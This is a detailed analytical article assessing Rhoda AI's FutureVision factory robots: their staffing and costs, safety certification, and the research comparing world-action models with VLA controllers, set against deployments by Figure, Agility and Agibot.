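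Under Rhoda's staffing plan, the new employee would train contract operators to work at each site in shifts. In Wolfsburg, the employee would eventually hand the day shift to "the third contract operator", which suggests one operator for each of three shifts. An outside service company would handle repairs that the operators can't manage, and Rhoda's staff would visit every month or quarter for maintenance. The site would also keep spare parts and written procedures for responding to errors.

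Such support is sensible when a company installs a new kind of robot, and conventional robots need maintenance too. But Rhoda plans to keep operators on shift after the initial period, so it evidently doesn't expect the robots to run unattended overnight. It's harder to infer how much help they will need, since one operator might spend the whole shift beside a single robot, or look after ten and mostly refill supplies.

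If the operators cost as much as the workers they replace, three operators, one per shift, would cost $200,000 to $300,000 a year. Mayfield forecasts that one robot would bring in about $100,000 a year, so each operator would have to look after two or three robots for the revenue just to cover the operators' pay.

The advert also mentions a "Remote Operations Center" at headquarters, and Rhoda lists experience with teleoperation or remote robot management as an advantage for the applications engineer role. Remote staff might only watch for faults and install software, or they might also steer a robot out of trouble. Steering would count as an intervention even if nobody at the factory touched the machine. To measure how autonomous the robots are, a customer would need the remote center's records as well as its own.

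In early December, Rhoda still had until the end of the month to meet its fourth-quarter deadline for the first deployments. In its profile, Simplify treats Rhoda's November hiring for fleet software, which manages groups of robots, as a sign that robots are already in the field. This is weak evidence, because a company also needs such software before its first large shipment. Rhoda may have started work in Wolfsburg without announcing it, and a customer might prefer that.

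### What the investors saw

Everyone who praised Rhoda in its launch material had invested in it. They probably saw more than the public did, because investors putting in a combined $450 million normally ask for private demonstrations and speak to customers. But none described what they saw.

Wiese credited the system with adapting to conditions that usually require a person, but he didn't name a factory, a task or a test, or say that he had watched the robot work. Patnam described what might happen once some company deployed capable robots at scale, and he praised Rhoda's "technical foundation, ambition, and execution capability". The release lists Khosla Ventures, founded by Vinod Khosla, among the backers but doesn't include a comment from him. Mayfield's post recounts a conversation with Singh and repeats the two-minute result in almost the same words as the release, so it doesn't independently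 confirm that result.

The investment is some evidence, since these firms could lose money. But venture investors can do well even if most of their companies fail. An investor who thought Rhoda might one day be worth $30 billion would break even, on average, at a 6% chance of success (1.7 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.06), ignoring the time involved and any new shares issued later. Investors could therefore have accepted the $1.7 billion valuation while thinking failure much more likely than success, so the valuation is little evidence of whether the robots were ready for a factory in March.

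### The arms Rhoda uses now

Wooten said Rhoda began by looking for a humanoid robot to buy, because it expected to need all the joints. After surveying more than 120 hardware options, it found that many humanoids broke down too often, lifted too little and lacked the safety certification factories require. Rhoda turned instead to seven-joint industrial arms, which would otherwise run conventional programs in a factory. It buys them from one company, which Wooten didn't name.

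Rhoda's deployment advert lists experience with Flexiv's Rizon arms as an advantage, which makes Flexiv a plausible supplier. Flexiv's *Rizon 7-Axis Robotic Arm* describes a certified arm with seven joints, which fits. The smallest version, the Rizon 4, would struggle with the jobs in Rhoda's videos. Robotic Gizmos, a gadget site, gives its maximum payload as 4 kg, so two of them could lift 8 kg together, less than one 10 kg box of bearings. If Rhoda uses Flexiv arms for decanting, it presumably uses a stronger model.

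Rhoda is developing its own humanoid, with two arms on a wheeled base, for jobs beyond the reach of a fixed arm. Wooten said wheels are faster and more reliable than legs, and let the robot carry a heavier load and a larger battery.

The new robot still seemed some way from a finished product in mid-2026. Rhoda AI's *Senior Actuator Engineer (Hands Team)* (2026), posted on 29 July, is an advert for someone to design the motors and gears for its hands. Prelude Ventures' *Senior Mechanical Engineer*, an undated Rhoda advert on the investor's job board, covers the wheeled base. The person hired would make basic design decisions, choosing the drive motors, the brakes and the type of suspension. Simplify noted that Rhoda had still not publicly launched a robot of its own.

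The trials so far therefore show only how FutureVision performs on fixed industrial arms. A mobile robot sees its workstation from a slightly different position each time it drives up, and its body may sway when it lifts something heavy, so customers would need new trials of the new robot.

### Lifting 25 kilograms for three years

Simplify lists a rated load of 25 kg for the new robot, which matches Singh's target for all-day lifting, and a peak of 40 kg. The two numbers differ mostly because of heat. An electric motor needs more current to produce more torque, and the heat from its windings grows with the square of the current. Leaving aside the arm's own weight, a 40 kg load produces about 2.6 times as much heat as a 25 kg load, or (40/25)². A motor can tolerate that for a few seconds but would overheat over a whole shift.

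The target of three years' reliable operation is at least as demanding. At 6,000 hours a year, a robot would run for 18,000 hours, or 540,000 two-minute cycles. Two seven-joint arms have 14 joints. For a 90% chance that none fails in that time, each joint needs about a 99.3% chance of surviving (0.9^(1/14) ≈ 0.993), assuming that the joints fail independently. A humanoid with jointed hands might have 40 motors, and each would then need a 99.7% chance.

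Rhoda can't yet have shown this with a complete robot, because the company was only about 27 months old in December 2026, judging by its 18 months in stealth before the launch. Its engineers can run individual joints hard on a test bench to find weaknesses sooner, and the current arms come from a more experienced manufacturer. Wooten also pointed out that factories already employ maintenance staff, so they can handle an occasional breakdown more easily than a home could.

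### Safety rules for a robot that chooses its own movements

Every factory robot needs an emergency stop, usually a red button within reach of the people nearby. Pressing it cuts power to the motors, either at once or after a controlled halt. The stop must work whatever the AI model is doing, so engineers keep the model out of the circuit. Once the power is off, brakes have to hold the joints, or a raised arm would drop its load.

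A two-legged robot needs power to keep its balance, so it might fall on somebody after an emergency stop. Wooten gave this as a reason for choosing wheels.

Wooten also said factory robots need a CE mark, or a UL standard in the United States, and that almost no humanoid companies have these certifications. The CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets the European Union's safety rules, and for many machines no outside body has to check it. A UL mark means UL Solutions, a testing company, has checked the product against a published standard. Flexiv's arms carry the CE mark and the ETL mark, a rival testing company's equivalent of the UL mark.

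A certified arm is only one part of a safe workstation. An arm that is safe to touch when its gripper is empty is not safe when it holds a blade for slitting tape. Part 1 of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it. Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the objects it handles and any fences. The 2025 edition also incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work close to people, and replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application".

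Certified arms also have safety functions, such as limits on speed, force and the space the arm may enter. Robotic Gizmos reports that 18 of the Rizon 4's safety functions meet performance level d of EN ISO 13849. At this level, a function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers calculate this rate from the circuit design and the known reliability of the parts.

Nobody could practically establish the same rate for a learned controller by observing it in operation. By the calculation used earlier for interventions, Rhoda would need three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years of continuous operation by one robot. A thousand robots would take four months, but they would have to run the same version of the model throughout, and Rhoda would have to deploy them before knowing whether they met that rate.

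The practical solution is to let the model choose movements only within limits that certified equipment enforces and the model can't override. Manufacturers also have a legal reason to keep the model separate from safety functions. The EU Machinery Regulation, which Rhoda names in its applications advert, is due to replace the current rules in January 2027 and will require outside assessment of some machine-learning systems that perform safety functions.

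However, the separation generally requires a larger fenced area or lower speeds than a conventional robot would. An engineer assessing a conventional robot can inspect its programmed path and protect the places where it goes. A learned controller has no fixed path, so the engineer must assume that the arm could go anywhere its limits allow, at any permitted speed and with anything it might be holding.

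Heavy loads make the problem worse. The Rizon 4 also passed a collision test at its elbow and wrist, according to Robotic Gizmos, but that arm carries only up to 4 kg. A 25 kg load has the same kinetic energy as a 4 kg load only if it moves at 40% of the speed (√(4/25) = 0.4). A robot that handles heavy boxes near people without a fence would therefore have to move slowly, and a job that takes two minutes behind a fence could take considerably longer without one. Rhoda hasn't said whether people could enter the robot's workspace during the two-minute evaluation.

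An arm's safety functions also cannot detect some dangers. Without exceeding any limit on speed or force, the robot could stack containers so badly that they fall an hour later, or leave a sharp strap hanging where somebody will walk into it. Engineers can check the result of each step in advance with a programmed robot, but with FutureVision they would have to test many disorderly cases and add inspections. The applications advert includes some of this work, such as deliberately introducing faults and listing the ways a system could fail.

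### Licensing FutureVision to others

Rhoda plans to license FutureVision through an API to customers with other hardware, according to TBPN Digest. It hasn't announced a licensee, a price or a date, and its recruitment in Europe focuses on robots as a service.

That order makes sense for an unproven product. When Rhoda supplies the arm, the model and the operators, it can find out whether a failure came from the gripper or from the prediction, and it keeps the recordings. A licensee would do part of that work itself and might not want to share recordings from inside its factory. Patnam hopes deployed robots will supply data on rare cases, but Rhoda needs access to those recordings to get it.

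Licensing would also raise the question of who is responsible for safety. If a factory connects FutureVision to a KUKA arm that has followed the same path for ten years, the workstation's safety assessment no longer holds, because it was based on the old path. Somebody has to redo it and may have to move the fences or lower the speed limits. Sriram reported for Reuters that manufacturers could deploy the robots without rebuilding existing systems. That may prove true of the machinery, but the workstation would still need a new safety assessment.

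## Does independent research support the idea behind FutureVision?

Outsiders can't test FutureVision, but other laboratories have published results for robot controllers built on the same idea. Researchers call these controllers *world-action models* (WAMs). The idea is that a model that has learned to predict video should cope better with changed conditions than a VLA model, which starts from images and text. The evidence is mixed. WAMs beat many VLA models under changed conditions, but the strongest VLA models do about as well, and it isn't clear that the advantage comes from generating video.

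### Where Rhoda's design fits

NVIDIA sorts WAMs by how they get from video to movement. Rhoda's DVA model is an *inverse-dynamics* WAM, which predicts the video first and infers the movements from it. A *joint-prediction* WAM generates the video and the movements together. A *representation-only* WAM learns to predict video during training, but at run time it goes straight from the current camera image to the movements, without generating a picture of, for example, a cardboard flap going up.

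The inverse-dynamics group also includes mimic-video, from December 2025. It uses one of NVIDIA's Cosmos video models and a separate decoder that computes the robot's movements from the video model's intermediate results. This saves time because the video model doesn't have to finish the video, but it also means engineers have no finished video to watch.

The model most similar to DVA is LingBot-VA, which Li and colleagues presented in January 2026 and NVIDIA attributes to the Chinese firm Ant Group. Like Rhoda's model, it is causal, uses a long visual history and predicts video before movement. Its developers started from Wan 2.2, an openly available video generator, and trained it further on 16,000 hours of recordings from several types of robot, whereas Rhoda relies on web video for variety. LingBot-VA 2.0 followed in July. According to *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models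 Need?* (2026), it encodes images and actions in a form that reflects what things are as well as how they look.

NVIDIA's own DreamZero, from February 2026, is a joint-prediction WAM. It starts from a larger Wan model with 14 billion parameters, and a single network removes noise from the future video and movements at the same time.

### Rhoda's two claims to be first

Earlier systems cast doubt on two of Rhoda's claims: that it was the first to pre-train a causal video model from scratch for robot control, and that it was the first to generate full video during real-time control.

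| System | First public | Video model | Output at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPi | 2023 | Trained from scratch | Video, then movements |
| GR-1 | 2023 | Trained from scratch | Future images and movements together |
| mimic-video | December 2025 | Borrowed (Cosmos) | Partly formed video, then movements |
| LingBot-VA | January 2026 | Borrowed (Wan) | Video, then movements |
| DreamZero | February 2026 | Borrowed (Wan) | Video and movements together |
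| Rhoda's DVA | March 2026 | Trained from scratch | Video, then movements |

UniPi's developers trained a video generator from scratch for robots three years before Rhoda's launch. But UniPi generated its video plan in open loop, and NVIDIA contrasts it with causal systems, so it doesn't refute Rhoda's claim to be first.

GR-1 comes closer. Its developers pre-trained a transformer similar to GPT-2 to predict internet video, then trained it on robot recordings. Such transformers normally predict only from what came before, so GR-1 looks like an earlier causal video model for robots. But it was tiny by current standards, with about 21 million parameters in the part that controls the robot, and it relied on separate image and language encoders trained by others. Rhoda may well have been the first to do this with a large, modern video generator, but that is a narrower claim.

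Few laboratories had the computing power to compete for that title. NVIDIA estimates that UniPi's video pre-training took about 167 zettaFLOPs (1.67 × 10²³ arithmetic operations). At NVIDIA's conversion rate, that is roughly 156,000 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Most researchers therefore start from an open model such as Wan, while a company with $450 million can afford to train its own.

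The second claim is weaker, judging by public dates. LingBot-VA and DreamZero both generate future video while controlling real robots, and both appeared before Rhoda's launch on 10 March. DreamZero makes about seven predictions a second, according to The Decoder's *World action models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*. That is at least as fast as the rate Wooten gave for Rhoda.

Rhoda could reply that the word "full" matters. Both rivals save time by removing only part of the noise from their predicted video, so their frames may be less finished than Rhoda's. Rhoda may also have had its system running before January, but it was in stealth then, so there is no public record of that.

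### A test with seven kinds of change

Most comparisons between WAMs and VLA models use LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test. It builds on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks for one robot arm, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. Many models now succeed in more than 95% of LIBERO's ordinary trials, so it no longer separates them well. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 episodes that keep the tasks but change the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of objects. In the usual version of the test, the models have trained only on ordinary LIBERO recordings, so they haven't practised with the changes.

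Zhang, Li and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, compared published models on this test in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (2026). Pi-0.5, a VLA, had the highest overall success rate at 85.7%, and the best WAM, Cosmos-Policy, reached 82.2%. But several other VLAs did much worse, including OpenVLA-OFT at 67.9%.

This result looks better for WAMs when the models' robot training data is compared. Cosmos-Policy's only robot data was recordings of the test tasks, while OpenVLA-OFT had trained on 970,000 robot recordings and Pi-0.5 on web data and many kinds of robot recording. Zhang and colleagues conclude that video pre-training can replace much of that variety, which is close to Rhoda's argument.

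They also built a harder test for two-armed robots, RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, with the same seven kinds of change. LingBot-VA succeeded 74.2% of the time on it and Pi-0.5 58.6%. Much of that gap was already there under ordinary conditions, where LingBot-VA scored 92.1% and Pi-0.5 78.4%. LingBot-VA kept 81% of its ordinary success rate and Pi-0.5 kept 75%, so LingBot-VA, the WAM, was more robust, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

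With the settings used for this test, LingBot-VA also took 5.2 seconds to compute each set of movements, compared with 63 ms for Pi-0.5. A simulator can pause during that time, but a real conveyor belt would have carried the box away. LingBot-VA's faster settings for real robots take 480 ms, but the researchers didn't report how well the model does on the test with those settings.

### Weak spots in viewpoint and background

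Overall scores don't show how much success rates vary with the kind of change. The October 2026 study *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* started with a basic WAM built on Wan 2.2. It succeeded in 94.3% of trials with altered lighting, but only 51.2% with a changed viewpoint and 62.0% with a changed background.

The researchers suspected that the problem was the way the model encodes images. A video generator compresses each frame into a code that it can redraw the picture from. That code has to preserve the pattern on a tablecloth, which doesn't matter to the robot, but it doesn't have to mark clearly where the cup ends and the table begins. The researchers therefore added features from DINOv3, an image model that is good at recognizing objects and their parts. Success rose to 83.9% with changed backgrounds and 64.2% with changed viewpoints. A version that combined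 DINOv3 with two other visual models, one of them trained on video, reached 87.3% overall.

LingBot-VA has different strengths. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 86.4% on LIBERO-Plus under viewpoint changes but only 40.9% with new backgrounds. The table compares these results with Pi-0.5's.

| Model | Lighting | Viewpoint | Background | All seven changes | Tested by |
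|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic WAM | 94.3% | 51.2% | 62.0% | 74.7% | *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* |
| Basic WAM with DINOv3 | 98.5% | 64.2% | 83.9% | 84.0% | The same study |
| LingBot-VA | 76.2% | 86.4% | 40.9% | 70.5% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Cosmos-Policy (WAM) | 96.5% | 75.8% | 88.9% | 82.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Pi-0.5 (VLA) | 96.9% | 75.4% | 94.6% | 85.7% | Zhang and colleagues |

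On the two-armed test, LingBot-VA showed the reverse pattern, scoring 91.3% with changed backgrounds but only 28.9% with changed viewpoints. Its training data probably explains the high background score. Li and colleagues trained it for RoboTwin on 25,000 recordings from heavily randomized scenes and 2,500 from clean ones, whereas ordinary LIBERO recordings vary much less. If this explanation is right, variety in the robot recordings can matter as much as the choice between a WAM and a VLA model.

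An unusual background can be especially harmful to a robot that acts on predicted video. Zhang and colleagues found that Cosmos-Policy predicted images accurately under noise and altered lighting, but that with some unusual backgrounds the predicted scenes were badly distorted and in the wrong colors. An inverse dynamics model given such a video would compute movements toward a flap that isn't there.

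Small gaps between models' scores in different papers mean little. *ResWAM* (2026) lists 71.5% for Cosmos-Policy, almost 11 points below Zhang and colleagues' figure. When Zhang's team reran π0, an older VLA model, with different software, it scored 69.4%, up from a previously published 53.6%. In October, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8% for a new WAM, 2.1 points above Pi-0.5. This gap is best read as a tie, particularly since Pi-0.5 dates from 2025.

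### Does the robot need to generate the video?

Rhoda's robot generates video before every movement, which takes time. *Fast-WAM* (2026), published in the same month as Rhoda's launch, tested whether WAMs need this step. The researchers trained a WAM to predict video but skipped video generation at run time, and it performed about as well as versions that generated video first. Removing video prediction from training reduced performance far more. The researchers concluded that the main benefit may come from what the model learns by predicting video during training.

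Later work found that this holds mainly under familiar conditions. Zhou and colleagues compared two WAMs that shared the same video model, training data and training budget. The part that chooses movements could draw on the predicted future in one model, but only on the current image in the other. On ordinary LIBERO tasks, they scored 97.8% and 96.9%. On LIBERO-Plus, the version with the predicted future scored 67.7% and the version without it scored 53.8%.

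The gap was much larger when the researchers held back whole groups of tasks and then showed the models video of them without a record of the movements. The WAM that used the future at run time completed 69.9% of those tasks, and the other completed 5.9%. This is some of the best evidence for Rhoda's general idea, because the robot had already learned how to move and then learned what to do from video. *iWAM* (2026) likewise found that Fast-WAM matched a video-first WAM on familiar tasks but fell well behind on new tasks and in new surroundings.

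Zhou and colleagues also found something less favorable to Rhoda. They stopped the video generation after the first of its ten passes, when the future frames still looked like pure noise, and let the robot act on the model's internal results. On one group of LIBERO tasks under changed conditions, that single pass raised the success rate by 26 points compared with using no predicted future. The remaining nine passes, which produce the clear picture, slightly lowered the success rate.

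They built a WAM around this finding. It scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus and took 75 ms per prediction, compared with 67.7% and 287 ms for the WAM that generated clean video. The model apparently produces a useful prediction of the future almost at once, and rendering it in detail adds little. If this also holds at Rhoda's much larger training scale, FutureVision could react faster by leaving its videos unfinished. Rhoda would then lose the video that lets engineers inspect what the robot is about to attempt, and its inverse dynamics model would have to work from something other than finished frames.

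Whether generating the future helps may also depend on what has changed. *Flex-π* (2026) describes a WAM that can run with or without this step. Including it worked better when the robot's starting position, the instruction, the image noise or the layout changed, but worse when the viewpoint, lighting or background changed. This may be because changes to the whole picture spoil the prediction, while the others leave it mostly intact.

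### Is video pre-training the reason?

NVIDIA lists three possible advantages of WAMs. Video may make movements easier to work out, help the model learn how words relate to physical changes, and keep it from learning the quirks of a small set of robot recordings. In NVIDIA's 2026 review, all three were still hypotheses that had not been tested in clean, matched comparisons. Researchers usually change the starting model, the training data and the training method at once, so nobody can tell which change made the difference.

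Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, tried to separate them. Their method trains a model to predict an encoded version of the future without generating images, so it works with almost any starting model. They applied the method to several starting models and tested the results on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus episodes. The version built on a vision-language model succeeded 81.1% of the time, the one built on an image generator 79.9%, and the one built on the Wan video generator 64.5%.

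The vision-language version reached 77.0% without learning to predict the future, and none of these models had any general robot training. This weakens the argument Zhang and colleagues draw from Cosmos-Policy, because a model trained on images and text can apparently also cope with changed conditions after seeing only a small set of robot recordings.

Yu and colleagues warn that the models also differ in architecture, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of pre-training or prove that video is a poor starting point. The video version was slightly ahead on ordinary LIBERO tasks, and it handled reworded instructions and new starting positions better. Most of its deficit came from viewpoint changes, where it scored 25.4% and the vision-language version scored 80.8%.

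Their firmer result is that learning to predict the future clearly helped, and that predicting it in encoded form helped more than generating video of it. With Wan as the starting model and the same architecture throughout, success on LIBERO-Plus was 45.6% when the model learned only movements, 55.3% when it also learned to generate future video, and 64.5% when it learned to predict the encoded future.

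Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in October, working with VLA models, in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* They gave one VLA model four different ways to predict encoded future images. All four raised its success rate on LIBERO-Plus, from 71.8% to between 72.9% and 76.2%. The gains were larger on long two-armed tasks, at 16 to 26 points. The benefit was less dependable when they added prediction to Pi-0.5, which already had extensive robot training. Two of the designs improved it by two or three points, one made almost no difference, and one made it worse by more than five points.

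The study also includes a test with moving objects, which is unusual and very relevant to a system that Rhoda says adapts in real time. Prediction raised the success rate in this test from 10.6% to 15.5% at best, and Pi-0.5 had a success rate of 9.6%. Prediction seems to help robots deal with motion, but all of these models still failed most of the time.

Rhoda presents the choice as one between models that learn from language and models that learn from video. These studies suggest that a VLA model can gain much of the advantage by learning to predict the future in some form. NVIDIA expects the next generation of robot models to combine both approaches.

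### Results on real robots

Simulation leaves out slipping grippers, glare and cables that catch, so comparisons on real robots are stronger evidence, but they are much rarer. DreamZero's developers ran the comparison most favorable to WAMs on their own system. Their paper, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), reports that DreamZero generalized to new tasks and environments more than twice as well as the best VLA models.

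RoboArena is a more independent check. In this public benchmark, real robots at different sites attempt a wide range of spoken or written tasks. In April 2026 DreamZero had a rating of 1,750, ahead of Pi-0.5 at 1,622. The ratings resemble Elo ratings in chess. On the usual Elo scale, DreamZero's 128-point lead would mean winning about 68% of direct comparisons with Pi-0.5.

DreamZero's lead is more impressive because its robot training data came from a single collection, with more than 50,000 recordings. But it is a very large model and needs powerful hardware. NVIDIA, which built DreamZero and had an incentive to praise it, called the result a positive signal but not proof that WAMs are the better default.

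Three of the controlled studies also used real robots, but none compared a WAM with a VLA model on them. Zhou and colleagues compared their WAMs on a two-armed robot with changed lighting, layouts and backgrounds. The WAM that used a noisy future succeeded 69.2% of the time, compared with 25.2% for the one that used only the current image. Ma and colleagues compared VLA models with and without prediction on four tasks, some with moving objects. Average success was 45.0% without prediction and between 56.3% and 73.8% with it.

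In the study of visual representations, the extra visual features raised success on a food-preparation task from 50% to 60%. With 20 trials per version, that is 12 successes instead of 10, which could easily be luck. The other three tasks also improved, so the features probably help, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

### How much carries over to Rhoda

These results make Rhoda's approach a reasonable bet. They don't support Singh's blunter statement that VLA models fail when they move into the real world. Pi-0.5 does well on LIBERO-Plus and had the second-highest of the four ratings that NVIDIA quotes from RoboArena.

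Rhoda's model could be better or worse than any of the WAMs in these studies. Most of them start from a video generator designed to make short clips, and many use only the current image, whereas Rhoda trained its model for continuous prediction with hundreds of past frames. A long history might help with a viewpoint change, because after a few seconds it would include frames of the robot's arm moving in the new view. Zhou and colleagues say their findings may not hold for models that have more than 5 billion parameters or general robot training. Rhoda hasn't released its model, so nobody else can check whether the findings hold for FutureVision.

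The disorder in these tests also differs from that in a factory. The objects are mostly rigid and light, nothing tears, and in LIBERO-Plus the changes are already in place when the robot starts. A WAM could do well in the tests and still fail when a bag splits and ten kilograms of bearings start to slide. Nor does a success rate of 85% on LIBERO-Plus mean that a factory robot would fail with one box in seven, because Rhoda trains its model on recordings of the customer's actual task, while the test deliberately excludes such training.

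The common weakness under viewpoint and background changes is probably the most useful warning for a customer. It could be a serious problem for the wheeled humanoid Rhoda is developing, whose viewpoint will keep changing, but may not matter much for a fixed arm, since the factory can bolt the cameras in place and leave the bench unchanged. A customer could test the current system in about an hour by moving one camera a few centimetres, covering the bench with a patterned sheet and counting how many boxes the robot still unpacks.

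## How does Rhoda's evidence compare with that of other factory robots?

A plant manager needs more than success rates like those in the LIBERO-Plus studies. The manager also needs to know how long each cycle takes, how much the robot produces in a shift compared with a worker, how long it runs before somebody has to help, and its *uptime*, the share of scheduled time in which it is able to work. All of these numbers depend on the conditions during measurement, so the manager should also ask how much the boxes, lighting and layout varied.

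Robot makers track similar measures. Hexagon Robotics, which makes a wheeled humanoid called Aeon, cares most about cycle time and human intervention, according to Koetsier's interview with its president, Arnaud Robert, *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (2026). Agility Robotics, whose two-legged robot Digit carries bins, gives its customers software that reports uptime, throughput and the mean time between incidents, according to Contrary Research. So makers and their customers often have these numbers, even if they don't publish them.

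### Why a faster robot can produce less

If a robot opens boxes, its useful output in a shift is

good boxes = (length of shift × uptime ÷ cycle time) × share of boxes opened correctly.

Uptime, excluding charging and planned maintenance, is the average running time between stops divided by the sum of that time and the average length of a stop.

Suppose that robot A opens a box every 60 seconds but needs help after every hour of running, and that each stop lasts 30 minutes because one technician looks after the whole hall. It runs for 60 of every 90 minutes, an uptime of 67%, so it opens 320 boxes in an eight-hour shift. Robot B takes 80 seconds per box but runs for eight hours between stops, and each stop lasts five minutes. Its uptime is 99%, so it opens about 356 boxes per shift, 11% more than robot A, although it takes a third longer per box.

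If somebody restarted robot A within five minutes, its output would rise to about 443 boxes, with no change to the robot. This may be one reason Rhoda plans to keep an operator on every shift in Wolfsburg.

Rhoda gave two minutes as the upper limit for a cycle in its manufacturing evaluation. At that speed, a robot can complete at most 240 cycles in eight hours. If it needed help twice per hour of running, a rate the decanting video barely rules out, it would complete about 206 cycles with five-minute stops and 120 with half-hour stops.

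### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its Figure 02 model at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. The robot took sheet metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that in 11 months the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours, put over 90,000 parts in place and so helped to build upwards of 30,000 cars.

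The company also published its targets. The robot had to finish a cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading, and place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift. The goal was zero interventions per shift. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) pointed out that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met these goals. The Miami Herald nevertheless reported that the robots had hit the targets for accuracy and cycle time "according to Figure AI", a stronger claim than the company made in its own account of the project.

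The published totals give a rough average of 150 seconds per cycle, since 90,000 parts at three per cycle make 30,000 cycles in 1,250 hours. That is well above the 84-second target, but it doesn't show that the robot missed the target. The robot may have spent much of its running time waiting for the line, and its early cycles were probably slower than its later ones.

Uptime is even harder to work out. Eleven months of ten-hour weekday shifts come to about 2,400 hours, so 1,250 hours would be roughly half the time available to one robot. However, Figure AI also mentions "six months of daily runtime", which would be about 1,300 hours and put uptime at 96%. Assembly Magazine counted two robots, which would halve either percentage if both were supposed to work every shift.

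BMW Group (2026) publicly called the project a success and said it showed that humanoids can safely perform precise, repeatable steps under real production conditions. No customer has yet publicly vouched for Rhoda. Figure also disclosed that the robot's forearm was the part that failed most often.

The job was more orderly than Rhoda's decanting, because sheet metal parts of one type all have the same shape and don't tear or spill. But it was more demanding in that the robot had to walk, and had to place each part within 5 millimetres in two seconds. A robot that tips bearings into a tote can be a few centimetres off without harm.

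BMW's next test is closer to the disorder Rhoda describes. In June 2026, the newer Figure 03 began picking unsorted parts out of large containers and placing them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) says the parts may be shifted, rotated or partly hidden, and that the robot corrects small errors as it works. A reporter for Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* watched it do this at the plant.

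Figure 03 runs on a VLA model, the type of controller that Singh said fails in the real world. One observed demonstration doesn't refute him, since neither company has published a success rate. BMW's spokesperson says in Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* that the aim for now is to validate the application and gain experience. Still, BMW is trying a VLA-controlled robot on a variable task inside a working plant, and Rhoda has no public equivalent.

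### Digit in a warehouse and a bearing factory

Agility has the longest record of the companies compared here. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, its humanoid robot Digit moves totes from mobile robots to a conveyor and stacks totes on the floor. The deployment was already running in June 2024, according to Crowe's *Agility Robotics' Digit humanoid lands first official job* (2024). By 20 November 2025, Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes in commercial deployment, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025).

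If the count began in late June 2024, Digit moved about 270 totes per weekday. That is 34 an hour over one eight-hour shift, or 17 an hour over two. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), a market analysis based on public announcements, estimates that all the Digits at the site together moved 13 to 20 an hour. It contrasts this with a trade show where a single Digit moved 66 an hour and 98% to 100% of cycles succeeded.

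A gap that large deserves attention, but it doesn't prove that Digit slows down or breaks down in a real warehouse. Agility's announcement doesn't state the number of robots or their hours, and the robots may have had to wait for totes. At a trade show, staff can keep totes coming. Rhoda's videos call for the same caution, because the boxes may have arrived more steadily than they would at a loading dock.

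Digit also works at a factory in Cheraw, South Carolina, owned by Schaeffler, a German bearing maker. According to New Market Pitch, it has worked eight-hour daily shifts there since early 2025, moving 11 kg baskets of bearing components from a stamping press to a washing machine. It works inside a transparent cage because it can't detect people, and an Agility contractor supervises it.

Digit's job is the closest comparison with that of Rhoda's decanting robot, which also moves about 10 kg of bearings at a time. Digit has worked shifts for months at a named factory, far longer than the 90 minutes for Rhoda's robot, but it carries baskets that keep their shape between two machines that don't move. Rhoda's robot has to get its bearings out of packaging that may be damaged. This evidence is therefore little help in judging whether Digit could do that job or whether Rhoda's robot could keep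 going for months.

Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours across all its customers, at nine sites, according to Crowe's *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (2026). Digit may have barely started work at some of those sites, since Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* refers to "deployment commitments" at nine facilities. Agility's 2025 sales of $1.8 million would pay for only about 18 robots for a year at the $102,000 annual price it plans to charge for its next model.

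New Market Pitch notes that even with so many hours, Agility hasn't published its uptime or mean time between incidents. Contrary Research reports that a third Digit charges while two work, so a customer has to pay for three robots to keep two working. Rhoda's fixed arms can run on mains power and don't need a spare to cover charging, an advantage that lasts until the company moves to its battery-powered humanoid.

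### Agibot on a tablet line

The Chinese company Agibot ran eight robots around the clock from 23 to 28 June 2026 at a factory in Nanchang where Longcheer Technology makes tablet computers. The robots loaded, unloaded and moved products with accuracy to within a millimetre. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), which reports claims by Agibot executives, adds that the robots distinguished good products from faulty ones with 100% success.

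That percentage covers only the sorting of products, so a robot could sort every tablet correctly while dropping some or stopping for help. The article doesn't give the cycle time or the number of interventions, and it calls the run a "prototype validation".

An intervention count would be very informative because the run was so long. Eight robots working for six full days accumulate 1,152 robot-hours. If nobody had helped them in that time, the 95% upper bound on the intervention rate would be about one per 384 robot-hours, or one every 48 shifts. The corresponding bound from Rhoda's decanting video is one every half hour. However, Agibot's job was probably much more predictable, since tablets of one model are identical and a production line normally delivers them in the same position.

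Agibot also disclosed that its first workstation took about four months to go live and that later copies took one to two weeks. Rhoda's "as little as ten hours" covers only the recordings for a new task. Rhoda would also have to install the arms, connect them to the factory's other equipment and pass the safety checks, and it hasn't said how long that takes.
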